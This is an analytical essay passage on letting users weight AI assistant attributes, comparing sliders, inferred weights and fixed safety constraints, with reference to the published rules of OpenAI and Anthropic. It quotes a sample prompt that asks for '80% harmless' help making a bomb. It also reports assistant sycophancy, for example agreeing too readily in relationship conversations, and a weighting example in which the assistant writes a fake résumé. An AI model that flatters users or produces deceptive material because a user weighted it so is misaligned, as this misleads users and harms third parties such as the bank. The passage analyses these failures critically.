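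Equal weights work only if each weight has the right sign. Nearly everyone wants more helpfulness, but some people prefer longer answers and others shorter ones. Dawes argues that people are good at choosing what to consider and knowing whether more or less of it is better, but bad at combining the information. This suggests asking users which attributes they care about and whether they want more or less of each, then weighting those attributes equally. This method would suit the people in Morris and colleagues' experiments who gave equal weight to everything they cared about. No study seems to have compared it with sliders or inferred weights for an AI assistant.

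Dawes also gives the best older evidence for inferred weights. In a 1971 experiment, psychology students predicted other students' grades from ten measures. The researchers fitted a linear model to each person's predictions, and every model predicted the actual grades better than the person it was based on. This is probably because a model applies the same weights every time, while a person's judgments also vary with context and irrelevant details.

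An inferred profile could likewise be more consistent than its user. But in the experiment, predictions could be checked against actual grades. An assistant has no such outside measure of what a user wants, and a choice that looks inconsistent may reflect a real difference between two situations. When people can name the attributes and have made many choices, asking for weights and inferring them often give similar answers, as in Morris and colleagues' studies of rental homes.

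### Different users, different methods

The split among favorites in Bo and colleagues' study matches an older result from recommender systems. *Each to His Own* (Knijnenburg, Reijmer and Willemsen, 2011) compared five ways of interacting with a website that recommended energy-saving measures based on their attributes. Most users, especially those who knew a lot about saving energy, were most satisfied with a hybrid of stated and inferred preferences. Novices and maximizers (people who keep searching for the best possible option) seemed to do better with an unpersonalized list of the most popular measures.

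The knowledge that mattered there was about energy. For an assistant, the equivalent would be knowing what a good answer looks like, and the same person could be an expert on one question and a novice on another. A programmer may know how much explanation they want with their code but not how a medical answer should balance caution and detail. For the medical question, a good default may serve them better than a slider or weights inferred from their coding sessions.

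### Inferring a setting and letting the user edit it

An assistant could combine both methods by inferring weights and showing them on sliders that the user can move. When Bo and colleagues' chatbot learned from messages, it displayed the current setting, such as "40% budget", but people couldn't change it directly. Two participants wanted to edit what it had learned. Another said it felt "judgy" to see the chatbot attribute a preference to them that they hadn't meant to express.

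The system then has to decide how much an edit counts against later behavior. One simple rule treats the user's number as equivalent to a certain number of choices. Suppose a stated helpfulness weight of 0.6 counts as much as ten choices, and the user then makes the 20 choices from the earlier example, which imply 0.84. The combined weight is

(10 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.84) / 30 = 0.76.

The user now gets response A instead of B. If the stated weight counted as much as 100 choices, the result would be 0.64 and the user would still get B. A higher count protects people who deliberately asked for something their choices don't yet reward, but it makes errors harder to correct for people who misjudged their weights. The system can't tell from the numbers alone which kind of person the user is, so it could show both numbers and ask.

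Asking is most useful when the user's reply would change the result. If the system estimates that the helpfulness weight is between 0.6 and 0.8, it can't predict whether the user would prefer answer A or answer B. It could show both once and use the choice to narrow the range. If the range were 0.75 to 0.9, A would score higher at every weight in it, and asking would waste the user's time.

Editing also requires attributes that people can understand, which is a problem for reward factorization. Many different sets of factors can produce the same predictions, because mixing the factors and adjusting everyone's weights to match leaves each user's reward unchanged. A learned factor may therefore be an unnamed mix of formality, length and humor. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label their factors from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, which produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal".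 But those factors came from simulated users whose preferences the researchers built from seven named attributes, so factors learned from real people may be harder to label.

A user who leaves an inferred setting alone may not have looked at it, as with the default algorithms on MovieLens. An occasional blind comparison between the inferred setting and the default would be better evidence of which one the user prefers.

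Some people may also want to delete an inference instead of correcting it. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) treats such inferences as personal information. It examines how 18 regular ChatGPT users judged inferences drawn from their own conversations, and what control they wanted over access to them. An inferred weight on brevity reveals little about a person, but a strong preference for budget options could suggest a low income. Resetting that weight to neutral would change the recommendations but wouldn't necessarily erase the inference.

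## Which attributes should users be allowed to weight?

A developer has to decide which attributes users can weight before the system can ask for or infer those weights. Researchers and companies have made different choices. Many experiments let users weight harmlessness. A sample prompt from Lee and colleagues reads "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful. How can I make a bomb?", and their method doesn't prevent a user from swapping the two numbers. ChatGPT's Characteristics menu, by contrast, covers only style.

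Researchers need attributes that conflict, as harmlessness and helpfulness often do, but their experiments aren't proposals for a product. Predicting which attributes conflict, as Tsoi and Dönmez set out to do, helps find the ones for which a slider would make a difference. Someone has to choose between conflicting attributes, but it doesn't have to be the user.

### A large weight is not a minimum

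A weighted sum lets a gain in one attribute make up for a loss in another, at a rate set by the weights. At "80% harmless, 20% helpful", one more point of helpfulness makes up for the loss of a quarter of a point of harmlessness. A higher weight on harmlessness means more helpfulness is needed to make up for the same loss, but if helpfulness scores have no maximum, a helpful enough answer can still outweigh any amount of harm.

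Gupta and colleagues' user, who wanted to get a bank job with a fake identity, can illustrate the alternative. Suppose the assistant has three possible answers:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total with 0.8 on helpfulness | Total with 0.1 on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.910 |
| Suggest honest ways to apply | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.905 |
| Write a fake résumé | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.270 |

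A user who puts 0.8 on helpfulness gets the fake résumé. The developer could prevent this by fixing the harmlessness weight at 0.9, but then the assistant refuses, because the large weight also magnifies the trivial difference between 1.00 and 0.95. A minimum works differently:

maximize w₁r₁ + … + wₖrₖ, subject to harmlessness ≥ 0.9.

This removes the fake résumé, and the user's weights then determine the choice between the other two answers. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the user gets the honest suggestions.

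The large weight can also be too lenient. Suppose that for another question, a safe answer scores 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.92 on harmlessness, and a riskier one scores 1.0 and 0.85. With a weight of 0.9 on harmlessness, the riskier answer wins by 0.865 to 0.848, although its harmlessness score is below the minimum. No single weight works for both questions, because the honest suggestions win only if the weight on helpfulness is above 0.11, and the safe answer here wins only if it is below 0.08.

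Developers usually train a model under a constraint with a program that raises the weight on harmlessness while the model falls short of the minimum and lowers it afterwards. This normally constrains only the average over many responses. A model that scores 1.0 on seven responses and 0.2 on the eighth averages 0.9, so it could meet a minimum of 0.9 while writing one fake résumé for every seven refusals. If a limit should hold every time, developers have to apply it to each response, for example by filtering out candidate responses that fall short.

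### The case for fixed limits

The ICML 2026 position paper *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control* treats this distinction, between goals that users can trade against each other and constraints that always hold, as a requirement for serving people with different values. It draws on multi-objective reinforcement learning for ways to represent trade-offs and move between them, and on safe reinforcement learning to define the constraints and the set of policies that satisfy them. It proposes learning reusable representations of both in training and applying each user's preferences when the model answers. In the bank example, the constraint would determine which answers are allowed, and the model would choose among them using the user's weights.

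The best reason to make an attribute a constraint, rather than let users weight it, is that other people could be harmed. A weight expresses what the user would give up, but if a user's fake résumé deceives a bank, the harm may fall on the bank and its customers, who have no say in the weight. The argument is weaker when the only person at risk is an adult who understands the risk.

A minimum also depends on an accurate scorer. If a harmlessness scorer rewards refusing innocent questions, like the earlier one about yogurt, users can avoid those refusals by lowering the weight on harmlessness, but not if harmlessness has a fixed minimum score. Constraints therefore need narrower definitions and more accurate scorers than weights do.

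### The case for wider control

People can have good reasons to want different safety settings. A nurse may need to know which dose of a drug is lethal, and a crime novelist may need a convincing threat. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) rejects a single safety standard for this reason. Its method trains a model to follow a written description of what is allowed, which authorized users can edit without retraining the model. A written description allows finer distinctions than a weight does. A game studio could permit violent dialogue but not instructions for real violence, whereas a lower weight on harmlessness would loosen the restrictions on both.

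Respect for adults' choices is another reason to give users control. The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its public rules for how its models should behave, includes the aim to "maximize users' autonomy and ability to use and customize the tool" as far as is safe and feasible. This argument doesn't cover children. OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Under these principles, the model should refuse to take part in dangerous activities or in violent or sexualized immersive roleplay. A service that gives adults more control than children therefore has to estimate which users are adults.

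A single default also disadvantages people with unusual preferences. *Position: General Alignment Has Hit a Ceiling* (2026) raises the concern that combining everyone's preferences can erase minority views. In *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues report evidence that standard alignment training may make models reflect a narrower range of views than the population holds. They propose benchmarks that give models credit for following arbitrary trade-offs.

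Defaults can also change without the user's involvement. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for signed-out users and those on its free and Go plans, according to a note reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Most of them may have welcomed the change, but those who preferred longer answers had to write an instruction asking for them.

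In *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models…*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) note that a few developers set the norms for hundreds of millions of people, and that personalization could make models more useful and less dominated by one culture. Without bounds, it could also lead to profiling, loss of privacy, reinforced biases and exploitation of vulnerable people. An earlier version, *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), proposed three tiers, in which users personalize a model within limits its provider sets, and the provider works within limits governments set. This would give elected governments some say over the outer limits, although a government could use that power to suppress views it dislikes.

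### What OpenAI and Anthropic let users change

OpenAI ranks its rules by authority, and higher levels win when rules conflict. Since September 2025 the levels have been, from highest to lowest, Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes hard rules as "explicit boundaries that are not overridable by users or developers". Hard safety rules take priority over a user's request for help making a bomb, while a request for a roast generally takes priority over a weaker rule against abuse.

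OpenAI published the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared it with the previous version and found this hierarchy essentially unchanged. Users can override user-level principles by explicitly asking, and context alone can override guidelines. A low number on an honesty slider would be a poor substitute for an explicit request, because it doesn't specify what the user agrees to. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules so that style can follow users' preferences more closely (KIberblick, *OpenAI's Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec's rules.

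Users can ask for a warmer tone, but only within limits. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec against language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The section is root-level, so users can't override it. For example, a user can't set up a companion that discourages them from seeing friends.

Anthropic published its rules for its Claude models on 21 January 2026 in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). The document lists a few hard constraints, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude should use these to rule out actions instead of weighing them against other considerations, so they work like the minimum in the bank example. Within Anthropic's limits, companies that build products on Claude can adjust its defaults, and users can adjust them further if those companies allow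 it, for example by asking for profanity or harsh feedback. Claude should examine requests to loosen its behavior more carefully than requests to be more cautious.

A slider could let users raise a minimum standard but not lower it. Someone who has stopped drinking could then exclude alcohol from every recipe, but nobody could use the slider to get a fake résumé.

Both companies let users adjust more than style, so the Characteristics menu is much narrower than what people can request in writing. The boundary between style and values is also disputed. OpenAI described the guidance it removed as style rules, but that guidance included a section on loving humanity. Mowshowitz considers this a value and thinks OpenAI should have given it more authority.

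Rules can also move between categories. In the October 2026 version, OpenAI moved its principle on controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level. The principle had asked agents to prefer reversible actions and to disclose irreversible ones. The practical change may be small, because users could already authorize many such actions, but side effects can include deleting files that a colleague needs. Companies have little independent advice on how to write model specs, according to Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), who offer some in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*.

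### Less accuracy, less candor, more agreement

Accuracy, candor and agreement are harder to classify than emojis or bombs, because people sometimes have good reasons to want less accuracy or candor, or more agreement.

Someone who asks how far away the Moon is may prefer "about 400,000 kilometers" to an exact figure with an explanation of its orbit. They give up some precision, and the word "about" shows that the figure is approximate. A lower weight on accuracy would also allow wrong answers, without indicating which ones are wrong. Users can't agree to a particular error without knowing about it, and if they knew, they would no longer believe it. Experiments with warm models suggest that users could also make this trade without touching an accuracy setting, by raising warmth. It would therefore make sense to let users choose precision, length and the amount of checking, with a fixed minimum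 for truthfulness.

That minimum shouldn't depend on whether the user seems to be the only one at risk, because the assistant often can't tell where its answer will be used. A parent who relies on a wrong dose may harm a child, and a wrong figure in a report may mislead everyone who reads it.

Candor includes how bluntly an assistant gives its opinion and how much it volunteers. Users can reasonably choose the bluntness, since a gentle criticism can contain the same information as a harsh one. They can also limit what the assistant comments on. Someone about to give a wedding speech may want only the grammar corrected, and a patient may not want to hear survival statistics today. In both cases the user knows roughly what the assistant is leaving out, whereas the person with the wine stain didn't know they needed the warning about bleach.

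Under OpenAI's current rules, a model can, for example, tell a user who is about to send an angry email that they may regret it, but the user decides whether to send it. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". An assistant set to low candor could make a similar compromise by mentioning a serious risk once, briefly, and then doing as the user asks.

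Low candor also differs from lying. OpenAI's definition of honesty, as summarized in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Askell and colleagues treat honesty as almost a hard constraint. Under either set of rules, a user who asks for gentler feedback should get the same assessment in gentler words.

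A general slider makes the least sense for agreement, because turning it up makes the assistant's praise less informative. Suppose half of a user's plans are good. A candid assistant praises 90% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones, so a plan it praises has a 90% chance of being good. If the user turns up agreement and the assistant now praises every good plan and 80% of the bad ones, that chance falls to 56%, barely above the initial 50%. The user then learns little from praise, although it may feel just as convincing.

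People may still choose such a setting, since participants in PRISM-X rated more sycophantic answers higher. It can also harm other people. For example, an assistant may agree too readily that a user's partner is to blame for an argument when the partner isn't there to give another account. In a passage that the programmer Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic reported sycophantic behavior in 25% of the relationship conversations it studied and 38% of those about spirituality.

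A request for one-sided help on a specific task avoids most of these problems. A student preparing for a debate can ask for the best arguments for one side and will know that the answer leaves out the other. Under OpenAI's current rules, GPT can take a side when asked, but otherwise it should approach questions objectively and not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. A permanent agreement setting would still make answers one-sided months later, when the user may have forgotten the setting and want an honest opinion.
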